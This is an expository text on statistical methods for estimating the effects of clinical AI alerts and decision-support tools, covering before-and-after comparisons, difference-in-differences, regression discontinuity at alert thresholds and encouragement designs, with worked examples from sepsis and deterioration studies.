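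The error figures also have weaknesses. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

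Korom and colleagues ran AI Consult in the control group with its alerts hidden, which let them see how clinicians responded to the alerts. By the end of the study, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% of visits in which the alerts were hidden. Among visits that set off at least one red alert for the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors, about twice the reduction in all visits. Randomisation does not protect this comparison from bias, because clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid red alerts. The share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other, so the visits that still set off an alert were no longer comparable between the groups.

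The way Penda introduced the tool may explain some of the remaining difference. In the first month, when clinicians had initial training but no coaching, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI Consult and treatment errors 4% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reductions were larger after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. Korom and colleagues attribute the larger reductions to this effort. But by then Penda had also made the software faster and clinicians had a month's practice, so the study cannot separate the effects of these three changes. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so the two studies tested different ways of introducing the tool.

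The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. Some of its control officers had therefore probably just spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult, and many had used the button version before that. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, these officers belong in the "removed" group rather than the "never" group. The trial would underestimate the benefit of introducing the tool in a clinic that had never had it if these officers kept what they had learned from it, and overestimate that benefit if losing it left them worse off.

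## Estimating the effect from routine data alone

Many hospitals switch a tool on for everyone at once or let clinicians decide when to use it, so they have only routine data to evaluate it with. Analysts can compare patients for whom staff did and did not use the tool, outcomes before and after its launch, or patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Each comparison relies on an assumption in place of random assignment. That assumption is usually hardest to defend when clinicians chose whether to use the tool, and easiest when the comparison is between patients on either side of the threshold.

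### Use against non-use

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and gives them a page to record whether they agree. It monitored the cohort of 590,736 patients mentioned earlier, from April 2018 to September 2020. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours (about 4,200, according to TechNewsLit) with nearly 2,700 whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

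The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the prompt group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for how the patients presented and how ill they were. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients the system also flagged as high risk. It also notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

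Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without the tool. At most, it shows the effect of responding promptly to an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 73% of all TREWS alerts within three hours. Slower responses were the exception, and the patients or shifts involved may have differed in other ways.

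The 3.3 points are the effect of promptness only if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, promptness was unrelated to other influences on survival. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of confounding, because clinicians plausibly respond faster to patients who are obviously unwell or clearly infected, and on better-staffed shifts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reported that the researchers described the result as an association.

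Severity could bias the result in either direction. If staff hurry to patients who are close to collapse, the prompt group will have more deaths and the benefit will look too small. But staff may also be slow to confirm sepsis in a frail patient with vague symptoms, or see less urgency in a patient near the end of life. Such patients would raise mortality in the late group and make promptness look more beneficial than it is.

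Workload could produce the whole gap. Suppose that prompt confirmation has no effect, and that of 1,000 patients, 600 fall ill on well-staffed shifts, where 13% die, and 400 on overstretched shifts, where 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts on well-staffed shifts and 30% on overstretched ones. The prompt group then has 480 patients from well-staffed shifts and 120 from overstretched ones, and 14.4% of them die. The late group has 120 patients from well-staffed shifts and 280 from overstretched ones, and 17.9% of them die. Prompt confirmation therefore appears to lower mortality by 3.5 percentage points. Skill could create a gap in the same way, if experienced doctors both answer alerts sooner and choose better antibiotics.

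Analysts can turn this arithmetic into a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong a hidden confounder must be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case,

bias = γ × δ,

where γ is the difference the hidden factor makes to mortality and δ is the difference between the two groups in how common it is. In the example, a well-staffed shift lowers mortality by 7 points and is 50 percentage points more common in the prompt group, so the bias is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 points. To account for all of the 3.3 points in the TREWS study, a factor with the same imbalance would have to change mortality by 6.6 points after the adjustment for recorded severity. That is a lot to expect of staffing alone. Staffing, skill and frailty together might manage it, and half as much bias would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to about zero.

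Tjandra and colleagues recommend several other checks. One uses a propensity model, which predicts who receives the treatment (here, a prompt confirmation) from recorded characteristics. If the model predicts this almost perfectly, overlap is poor. Weak prediction suggests good overlap only if the model is well specified, and it provides no reassurance about hidden confounders. To check for those, analysts can use a negative control, repeating the analysis with a treatment that should have no effect. For example, they could test whether patients also survive more often when their clinicians promptly answer a reminder to update the allergy list. If so, the link between promptness and survival probably reflects the staff more than the sepsis alert.

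Analysts should adjust only for what staff recorded before the alert. Antibiotics given afterwards are part of how a prompt response helps, so adjusting for them would hide some of the benefit. In the ward study of cardiac-arrest alerts, a patient who dies before anyone responds counts in the late group, which makes a prompt response look more beneficial than it is. Analysts can avoid this by including only patients still alive three hours after the alert and counting deaths from then on in both groups.

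Comparing whole units keeps clinicians' choice of patients from biasing the estimate. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 adults in four units of a New York hospital. The software sent deterioration alerts in some units and only computed them in others, so analysts could identify patients in both groups who met the same criterion. But with only four units, analysts cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of differences in leadership or staffing.

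### Before and after the launch

A before-and-after comparison also avoids bias from clinicians choosing which alerts to act on, because it counts every eligible patient after the launch, whether or not staff acted on the alert. It assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the alert, apart from changes due to patient differences that the analysts adjusted for.

Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of the Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas, published in NEJM AI in 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality among patients with scores above 60 fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of their stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

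The rise in calls gives a rough check on the size of the effect. An 18% reduction in the odds of death, starting from 23.1%, is a fall of about 3.3 percentage points. If the extra calls alone had caused this fall, they would have prevented 3.3 deaths for every 12.2 additional patients seen, or more than one in four. That seems more than a bedside visit could achieve. Some of the fall may come from earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway, or from better care by newly trained staff, and the rest may be unrelated to the tool.

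The new electronic record system is one possible confounder. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the tool had gone live across the group that March, while the group was still installing Epic's record system, which it expected to finish in October. A new record system changes how staff order tests, chart observations and find information. If a hospital introduced the record system and the alerts at about the same time, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

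Better charting could lower the measured mortality without saving anyone. Suppose that 1,000 patients score above 60 before the launch and 231 of them (23.1%) die. If nurses then chart more completely, another 300 less severely ill patients might score above 60, of whom 15 die. Mortality among high-risk patients falls to 246 of 1,300, or 18.9%, although just as many people die in the hospital as before. Risk adjustment removes this error only if it captures how the additional patients differ. Analysts can check for the error by comparing the share of admissions with scores above 60 in each period and by looking at deaths among all inpatients. RWJBarnabas reported a 15% relative fall in inpatient mortality after six months of group-wide use, which suggests that reclassification is not the whole explanation, but the group was still testing that early figure for statistical significance.

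Mortality may also have been rising or falling before the launch. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* (2011) compared about 77,000 discharges before a hospital introduced such a team with 79,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, a relative risk of 0.887. At the old rate, there would have been 1,225 deaths in the second period, and there were 1,086. But mortality had been rising over the previous three years, and if that trend had continued there would have been 1,350. Allowing for the trend changed the relative risk to 0.825. It also widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.817–0.963 to 0.694–0.981, because the trend was uncertain. If mortality had already been falling, ignoring the trend would have exaggerated the benefit.

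An interrupted time series includes the earlier trend in the model. If Yₜ is mortality in month t and the tool starts in month t₀, analysts fit

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + d(t − t₀)Aₜ + error,

where Aₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The first two terms continue the old trend, c is the sudden change at the launch, and d is the change in slope. The estimated effect k months after the launch is therefore c + dk. If mortality was 10% and already falling by 0.05 points a month, the model expects 9.4% a year later without the tool, and counts only a departure from 9.4% as an effect.

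This analysis assumes that the old trend would have continued without the tool. Analysts can test the statistical model by setting the launch date a year too early, in which case it should find no effect. They also need to adjust for season. A before-and-after evaluation of a deep learning sepsis model, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, adjusted for case mix, patient numbers, season and trend, and found a 17% relative reduction in mortality. These checks and adjustments can't separate the tool's effect from that of another change that started in the same month.

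*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a preprint about Epic's sepsis model, shows why before-and-after comparisons need to account for other changes over time. The researchers trained models on 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the sepsis scores, then used them to predict what would have happened in 14,254 later encounters without the tool. The models predicted 1.82% mortality, but observed mortality was 1.21%. A sepsis alert is unlikely to prevent a third of all inpatient deaths, because many have causes other than sepsis.

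The earlier period ran from June 2023 to August 2024, and the later one from 21 August to 26 December 2024. Only the earlier period included January and February, when respiratory infections are often at their worst. The share of patients with sepsis also fell in the unadjusted comparison. Early antibiotics may stop some infections from becoming sepsis, but a change in the patients or in coding seems more likely to explain the fall. Comparing the later period with the same months of 2023, which fall within the earlier period, would be a simple way to check for a seasonal effect.

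Estimates can also be biased when a hospital launches a tool after an unusually bad year, because outcomes would tend to improve even without the tool. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* analysed 172 warnings sent to 93 English hospital trusts about high death rates for particular diagnoses or procedures. Monthly deaths rose for a year before a warning and fell directly after it, while admissions and expected mortality stayed constant. The warnings may have helped, but some of the excess deaths that prompted them were probably due to chance, so deaths would have tended to fall anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

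### Difference-in-differences

Hospitals that did not introduce the tool can show how mortality would have changed anyway. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts their change from the change in the hospitals that did introduce it:

effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before),

where T is the average outcome in the hospitals with the tool and C is the average in the comparison hospitals. If mortality falls from 10% to 8% in the first group and from 9% to 8% in the second, the estimate is −2 − (−1) = −1 point. Lasting differences between the hospitals cancel out, and so does anything that affects both groups equally, such as a mild winter.

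The parallel trends assumption is that mortality would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. Analysts usually check whether mortality changed by similar amounts in both groups over several years before the launch. If it did, the assumption is more credible but not proven, since the trends could still have diverged after the launch for reasons unrelated to the tool.

The estimated effect can also depend on whether changes in mortality are measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose mortality in the comparison hospitals had fallen from 5% to 4%. The estimate would still be −1 percentage point, but mortality would have fallen by a fifth in both groups, so the estimated relative effect would be zero. Choosing comparison hospitals with similar mortality at the start largely avoids this problem.

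The method typically fails when something else changes only in the hospitals with the tool. RWJBarnabas started with its flagship hospital in May 2023, tested the alerts at three more hospitals later that year and extended them to the rest of the group in March 2024. Hospitals still waiting for the tool could have served as a comparison for several months, but a hospital that installed the new record system then would have distorted the result. In a staggered launch, analysts should compare each hospital that gets the tool only with those still waiting. If they also compare it with hospitals that already have the tool, and results there are still improving as staff get used to it, the calculation will subtract that improvement from the newcomer's estimated effect.

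*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews nursing-related research. It accepted difference-in-differences and interrupted time series with an explicit counterfactual, but not before-and-after comparisons without a control. It found only ten eligible evaluations of machine-learning tools, including randomised ones. Some reported lower mortality or fewer escalations of care, but several of the controlled estimates showed no effect or were imprecise.

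### Regression discontinuity at the alert threshold

Patients with scores of 64.9 and 65.1 are almost equally ill, but if the threshold is 65, only the higher score sets off an alert. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Robert Gallo and colleagues used this similarity to evaluate the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. Four general medical units introduced the system during 2021 and admitted 9,938 adults between then and November 2022.

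The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The analysis had four steps:

1. Give each patient one score. Gallo and colleagues took the highest score during the stay, ignoring any scores after an escalation or death.
2. Keep only patients near the threshold. A window of 7 points on either side left 963 patients, 953 of them with complete background data.
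3. Fit a straight line on each side that relates the score to the risk of escalation. Patients nearer to 65 count for more, with a weight that falls from 1 at the threshold to 0 at the edge of the window.
4. Extend both lines to 65 and subtract the risk on the lower side from the risk on the upper side.

The lines are necessary because risk rises with the score. Suppose that without an alert, the risk of escalation is 40% at a score of 65 and rises by 2 percentage points per point, and that the alert lowers it by 10 percentage points. If patients are evenly spread across the window, 33% of those below the threshold will have an escalation and 37% of those above it. Comparing these averages makes the alert look harmful. At a score of 65, the two lines reach 40% and 30%, which correctly gives a reduction of 10 percentage points.

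The estimand is the average effect of the alert for patients at the threshold, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | score = 65]. The method assumes that each potential outcome changes smoothly with the score around 65, so that only the alert can cause a jump there. The assumption fails if staff can adjust scores to move patients across the threshold, or if the same threshold also triggers something else, such as a compulsory review by a senior doctor.

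At Stanford, the estimated fall in escalations was 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). There was no clear effect on deaths.

| Outcome | Window on each side | Change, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of care | 7.00 | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation or death | 8.17 | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
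| Response team call or cardiac arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The choice of window trades variance against bias, because a narrow window contains few patients and a straight line may fit badly in a wide one. The standard automatic procedure produced a window of 6.09 points for the main outcome and an estimated fall of 11.9 percentage points, but Gallo and colleagues thought an outlier had influenced this result and chose 7 points as a more conservative window. The estimates favoured the alert at every width from 1 to 15 points. However, the confidence intervals included zero beyond 9 points, so the evidence for a benefit is fairly fragile.

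Other checks supported the design. Patients did not bunch on either side of 65, as they might if staff had manipulated the scores. Age, existing illnesses and the day of the highest score showed no significant jump at 65. As a placebo test, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had computed without sending alerts, before the launch or in other units. Among the 1,731 patients in the window, they found a non-significant rise of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 9.1). If something other than the alert had caused a 10-point fall at 65, it would probably have shown up in this test.

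The placebo test cannot detect problems that the alert itself creates, and using each patient's highest score may create one. That score can come after the alert, so treatment may change it. Suppose that, with or without the alert, 100 patients would have peaked at 66 and 40 of them would have had an escalation. Another 50 would have climbed to 80, with 35 escalations, but treatment after the alert stops their scores at 66. If treatment also cuts their escalations to 10, the analysis finds 50 escalations among 150 patients just above the threshold, or 33% instead of 40%. This difference would be misread as a benefit for patients at the threshold, when the alert actually helped much sicker patients. If treatment cuts the 35 escalations only to 30, the analysis finds 70 among 150, or 47%, and the alert appears harmful even though it prevented five escalations.

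Gallo and colleagues expected any such distortion to make the alert look less effective, but the example shows that it can also make it look more effective. They were reassured to find little or no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the highest one, but a patient whose score stopped rising because of the alert would also show no delay. The lack of bunching just above 65 is better evidence against distortion, though with only 350 patients on that side, a modest amount could go unnoticed. An alert that changed neither scores nor outcomes could not cause this distortion, so the jump still suggests that the alert had some effect, but it is less certain how large the benefit was and which patients had it.

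Analysts could avoid the problem by using a score from a fixed time before any alert, such as eight o'clock on the second morning. Some patients scoring just below 65 at that time would set off an alert later, so analysts would need an instrumental-variable analysis to account for this imperfect uptake.

The outcome is a further weakness, because staff decide whether to call the rapid response team. An alert may lead them to call sooner, or the nurse and physician may deal with the problem themselves and not call. Neither change by itself shows whether the patient is healthier. At RWJBarnabas, where alerts went to the response team, calls rose by 12 percentage points while mortality fell. That system might well have looked harmful if judged by Stanford's main outcome.

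Transfers to intensive care also depend on decisions. If the meeting after an alert sometimes led doctors and families to agree that intensive care was no longer appropriate, transfers would fall without any improvement in health, and some of those patients would die on the ward. Adding deaths to the main outcome reduced the estimated benefit from 10.4 to 7.0 points, but this is only weak evidence that such decisions occurred, because the time windows differ and the intervals are wide. Deaths depend less on staff discretion, but the interval for the effect on deaths runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence of fewer escalations, but the effect on survival remains uncertain.

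A fixed threshold also removes overlap everywhere except at the cut-off. The probability of an alert is 0 below 65 and 1 from 65 upwards, so every patient with a score of 80 gets one, and no amount of data from such a system can show what would have happened to them without it. A regression that adjusts for the score will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the pattern among patients below 65 continues far above it. Of the 771 patients at Stanford who reached 65 and had complete data, 350 were within the window. The main estimate excludes the other 421, who were the sickest.

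Some patients above a threshold go without an alert, but they rarely make a fair comparison group. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software at RWJBarnabas suppressed alerts for patients who were already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who had set off a response call or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. Those patients differ from patients who received alerts in ways that affect survival.

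Gallo and colleagues suggest that the alert may be redundant for patients with very high scores, because staff can already see they are deteriorating, and that patients with low scores may have little to gain. A hospital could test this by changing the threshold. If it used 60 for some months and 70 for others, analysts could estimate the effect at both scores. Records from a period of silent running also include patients at every score without an alert, but using them requires the assumptions of a before-and-after comparison.

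### When an alert changes later outcomes

A successful alert changes the records that hospitals later use to judge the algorithm. Suppose that, without alerts, 300 of 1,000 high-scoring patients and 90 of 9,000 low-scoring patients would have a cardiac arrest. With only these two score levels, the AUROC is 0.85. After the launch, alerts prevent 200 of the 300 arrests among high-scoring patients. The hospital now has 190 arrests instead of 390, but the share of high-scoring patients who have an arrest has fallen from 30% to 10%, and the AUROC has fallen to 0.72.

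*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's system for running its own algorithms in the medical record. It points out a similar problem with algorithms that discourage unnecessary laboratory tests. If clinicians stop ordering the tests with the most predictable results, those results never enter the record, and the algorithm's accuracy can be measured only on the difficult cases that remain.

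However, a fall in accuracy after a launch is not evidence of success. For five weeks in early 2023, Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 algorithms that predict laboratory results, so no clinician saw the predictions. The AUROCs were still 0.01 to 0.08 lower than on past records. The researchers suggest that the data had drifted, some information was unavailable in real time, or the live data did not quite match the training data. Hospitals should therefore compare accuracy after the launch with accuracy during silent running. Even then, they can't use accuracy alone to tell an effective alert from a change in patients.

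Retraining on the new records can undo the benefit. In the example, a retrained algorithm would predict a 10% risk of arrest for patients with the old warning signs. If the hospital sends alerts only when the predicted risk is above 20%, these patients would no longer trigger one, staff would stop giving the treatment that kept their risk down, and the number of arrests would return to 390. The 10% was a correct prediction for patients with an alert, but the hospital needs to know their risk without one.

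Analysts who estimate expected mortality with a model trained on records from after the tool's launch will find little difference between expected and observed deaths, because the expected figure already includes the tool's benefit. They should train the model only on records from before the launch, as in the preprint on Epic's sepsis model.

Corbin and colleagues' remedy is to hide the output for a random share of patients and weight the results. If the software hides 10% of the alerts in the example, about 100 high-scoring patients go without one and about 30 of them have an arrest. Each patient counts as ten, so the estimate is 300 arrests among 1,000 patients, which is the true risk without alerts. The alerts would have prevented about 20 of those 30 arrests. Once a hospital has good evidence that an alert works and stops hiding it, analysts must rely on records from before the launch,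 which become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

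## Randomising encouragement to use a tool

Once every clinician has access to a tool, a hospital can randomise access only by taking the tool away from some of them. An encouragement design avoids this by randomising only the encouragement, such as a prompt, a training session or a default setting that opens the tool automatically. The design would have suited the earlier, button-operated version of AI Consult, which clinical officers used in fewer than half of visits.

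### Users and non-users within a trial

Random assignment does not make users and non-users of a tool comparable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American physicians to write management plans for six cases each, adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote two plans with conventional resources, two with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 through a chat interface, and two with any resource they liked. Software scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated, with heavier penalties for more dangerous errors.

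Physicians scored higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. This is an intention-to-treat comparison, so differences in skill do not bias it. But some physicians did not use AI when they could, and the gap was larger in an as-treated analysis, which compared plans by actual use. The researchers counted a plan as AI-assisted if the physician had sent the chat at least one message or reported using AI, and put all the others in one group.

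The paper's methods section describes the as-treated analysis as "exploratory and non-causal", because use may depend on the clinician's skill and the difficulty of the case. Careful physicians might both consult the AI and write fuller plans, which would exaggerate its benefit. If physicians used it mainly for cases they found hard, the benefit would look too small. The discussion section is less cautious, stating that physicians who declined the AI "missed out on much of the benefit". The randomised comparison shows only that access raised scores on average.

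In routine data, there can be no overlap between users and non-users of a tool. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* reports that use of a tool for choosing hormone doses in fertility treatment was completely confounded with the doctors' experience. The researchers detected no difference in live births, but could not tell whether the tool had made up for a lack of experience.

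### Compliance types

Each admission in an encouragement trial has a compliance type, which depends on whether the clinician would use the tool with and without encouragement.

| Compliance type | With encouragement | Without encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| complier | uses the tool | does not use it |
| always-user | uses the tool | uses the tool |
| never-user | does not use it | does not use it |
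| defier | does not use it | uses the tool |

The types describe admissions rather than clinicians, since the same doctor may open the tool unprompted for a puzzling patient and ignore every prompt for a straightforward one. Analysts cannot observe an admission's type directly, because each admission either gets a prompt or does not. For example, if a doctor uses the tool after a prompt, the admission may be a complier or an always-user.

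### Deriving the complier effect

Let p be the share of admissions of each type, and E the average effect of encouragement on their outcomes. The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the weighted average

ITT = p(complier) × E(complier) + p(always) × E(always) + p(never) × E(never) + p(defier) × E(defier).

Four assumptions reduce this to a simple ratio:

1. Independence: encouragement shares no uncontrolled cause with the outcome. Random assignment ensures this, so both groups have the same mix of types apart from chance. The difference in outcomes between the groups therefore estimates the ITT, and the difference in use estimates p(complier) − p(defier).
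2. The exclusion restriction: encouragement affects the outcome only by changing whether the clinician uses the tool. It changes nothing for always-users and never-users, so E(always) and E(never) are zero. For compliers, E is the effect of using the tool.
3. Monotonicity: encouragement never makes a clinician less likely to use the tool. There are then no defiers, so p(defier) is zero.
4. Relevance: encouragement does increase use, so p(complier) is above zero.

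What remains is ITT = p(complier) × E(complier), and the difference in use equals p(complier). Dividing one by the other gives

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use.

The derivation also requires the two conditions that apply to any potential outcome: a single version of the tool, and no interference between patients.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital randomises prompts to open a deterioration score, with 5,000 admissions in each group. Clinicians use the score for 60% of admissions with prompts and 20% without. A bad outcome, such as death or an emergency transfer, follows in 9.2% of admissions with prompts and 10.0% without. The effect of encouragement is therefore −0.8 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference in use, 0.40, gives a complier effect of −2.0 points.

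The 95% confidence interval for the effect of encouragement runs from about −1.95 to 0.35 points. Dividing both ends by 0.40 gives about −4.9 to 0.9 for the complier effect. This ignores the uncertainty in the difference in use, which is tiny here. Division makes the estimate larger but does not strengthen the evidence, so the second interval includes zero whenever the first does.

The next table shows a set of outcomes that would produce these results.

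| Compliance type | Admissions in each group | Bad outcomes without prompts | Bad outcomes with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| always-user | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 180 (18%) |
| complier | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 160 (8%) |
| never-user | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 120 (6%) |
| all | 5,000 | 500 (10.0%) | 460 (9.2%) |

Analysts can work out these rows even though they cannot classify every admission. If there are no defiers, anyone who uses the score without a prompt is an always-user, and anyone who does not use it despite a prompt is a never-user. The prompted group has 3,000 users with 340 bad outcomes. Subtracting the 1,000 always-users and their 180 bad outcomes leaves 2,000 compliers with 160. The same subtraction among non-users in the unprompted group gives 200 bad outcomes among compliers. Analysts can calculate the compliers' average age or severity the same way to describe the patients to whom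 the estimate applies.

As-treated and per-protocol analyses of the same data would both be misleading, because the always-users are the sickest patients and the never-users the healthiest. In the as-treated analysis, 520 of the 4,000 users (13.0%) and 440 of the 6,000 non-users (7.3%) in both groups combined have a bad outcome, so using the score appears to add 5.7 percentage points of risk. In the per-protocol analysis, which keeps only prompted users and unprompted non-users, the apparent increase is 3.3 points.

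Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, note that monotonicity is untestable in the sense that data can refute it but never confirm it. If the assumptions hold, a clinician who would use the score for an admission without a prompt would also use it with one. Apart from chance, the prompted group should therefore have at least as many admissions as the unprompted group in which the score was used and the outcome was bad, and at least as many in which it was used and the outcome was good. Here the prompted group has 340 against 180 with bad outcomes and 2,660 against 820 with good ones, so the data pass this test.

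The main drawback of the design is that it needs many more patients. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, and a 40-point difference in use between the groups shrinks a 2.0-point effect to 0.8 points. The trial therefore needs about 1 ÷ 0.40² = 6.25 times as many patients as one with full compliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, a trial with full compliance needs about 3,200 admissions per group, while the encouragement trial needs about 21,000. The ratio is slightly above 6.25 because the outcome varies a little more at 9.2% than at 8%. With 5,000 admissions per group, the hospital in the example would probably have missed a worthwhile benefit.

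Weak encouragement greatly increases the sample size needed. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* (Mody, Filiatreau and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of food assistance for older people in North Carolina, in which randomised outreach raised enrolment from 0.7% to 5.3%. By the same formula, this difference of 4.6 percentage points requires about 470 times the sample of a trial with full compliance. A sample that large is usually practical only if routine records already contain the outcomes. The study did find fewer hospital admissions among people who enrolled because of the outreach.

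A hospital deciding whether to send prompts needs the −0.8 estimate, because it includes clinicians who will ignore the prompts. The −2.0 estimate is more useful for comparing hospitals with different levels of use. Mody and colleagues cite an analysis of several trials that randomised invitations to colon cancer screening. The effect of an invitation varied with how many people accepted, but the estimated effects of being screened were very similar across the trials.

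Tools that work through clinicians' behaviour may be less consistent. Mody and colleagues stress that different forms of encouragement can reach different people and change how they use an intervention. A gentle reminder might persuade only doctors who already like the score, while compulsory training might also persuade sceptics, who act on it less often. Trials of these two forms of encouragement would not show the effect of making the score compulsory for never-users, whose patients in the example are at low risk and may have little to gain.

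### Computer reminders for influenza vaccination

In *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects*, Angrist and Imbens connect the name "encouragement design" with a 1984 study by Powers and Swinton of preparation for an American postgraduate admissions test. In a working paper, they noted that an experiment is attractive when researchers need not deny treatment to anyone eligible. This is useful for studying vaccines that health officials already recommend, because withholding them from high-risk patients for a trial would be hard to justify.

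In an early medical example, a teaching practice in the United States randomised its physicians between 1978 and 1980 to receive, or not to receive, a computer-generated reminder when a patient with an appointment was eligible for a flu vaccine. *Effects of computer reminders for influenza vaccination on morbidity during influenza epidemics* (McDonald et al., 1992) reports the results for 4,555 high-risk patients. Physicians who received reminders vaccinated eligible patients twice as often as the others. As the epidemics grew over the three winters, hospital admissions and emergency visits followed significantly different trends in the two groups. McDonald and colleagues thought greater use of the vaccine was the most likely explanation.

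In *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) examined that explanation using data on 2,893 patients from 1980, when the epidemic was severe.

| | No reminder | Reminder | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 19.0% | 30.7% | +11.7 |
| In hospital with respiratory problems | 9.2% | 7.8% | −1.4 |

The vaccinated patients were older than the unvaccinated patients, and more of them had chronic obstructive lung disease (34% compared with 26%). An as-treated analysis that ignored these differences would suggest that the vaccine had no effect, since 8.4% of vaccinated and 8.5% of unvaccinated patients were hospitalised. Dividing −1.4 by 0.117 gives a complier effect of −12 points, a reduction larger than the overall hospitalisation rate. Hirano and colleagues used a Bayesian model that keeps every risk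 between 0% and 100%. Under the standard assumptions, it gave a complier effect of −8.2 points, from 12.1% without the vaccine to 3.9% with it. This estimate was very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

Hirano and colleagues doubted the exclusion restriction for patients who would have been vaccinated anyway. A reminder might lead a physician to vaccinate such a patient earlier, give advice on avoiding infection or provide other treatment. The assumption seemed safer for never-users, whose physicians presumably saw little risk from flu. They therefore ran the model again, letting the reminder affect always-users directly, and estimated that reminders lowered hospitalisation by 5.3 points (standard deviation 3.2) among always-users and 3.7 points (standard deviation 7.8) among compliers.

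This result arises because the model's estimates imply that about 2.2% of all patients in each group were both vaccinated and in hospital, even though the reminder group contained many more vaccinated patients. Either the additional vaccinated patients almost never went into hospital, or the reminders also protected patients who would have been vaccinated anyway. The second explanation is more plausible, because no vaccine is likely to prevent almost every respiratory admission.

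The vaccine may still have been effective, because the complier estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. The result also depends partly on the model's form and its prior distribution. The data did not include which patients shared a physician, so the model treated patients as independent and probably understated the uncertainty. But the reanalysis undermines the claim that the vaccine explained the difference. Randomly assigning the reminders provided evidence that they may have helped, but could not establish the mechanism.

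### Prompts, training and defaults for predictive tools

A prompt to open a sepsis score has the same weakness as the flu reminder, because it also reminds the nurse about sepsis. The nurse may examine the patient and call a doctor without opening the score. Training can have a larger direct effect if it teaches staff to recognise sepsis as well as to use the software. In their framework for repeated use, Wang and Baiocchi assume that showing an algorithm's output affects a patient only through the clinician's decision for that patient. An encouragement trial requires the stricter assumption that the prompt changes the decision only by getting the clinician to use the tool.

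Division magnifies any violation. If the prompt directly changes the average outcome by d, the error in the complier effect is

bias = d ÷ difference in use.

In the worked example, suppose the prompt also makes staff more vigilant, which lowers everyone's risk by 0.2 points. The effect of encouragement becomes −1.0 points, and the estimated complier effect changes from −2.0 to −2.5 points. If the prompt had raised use by only 10 points, the same vigilance would add 2.0 points to the estimated benefit, doubling it.

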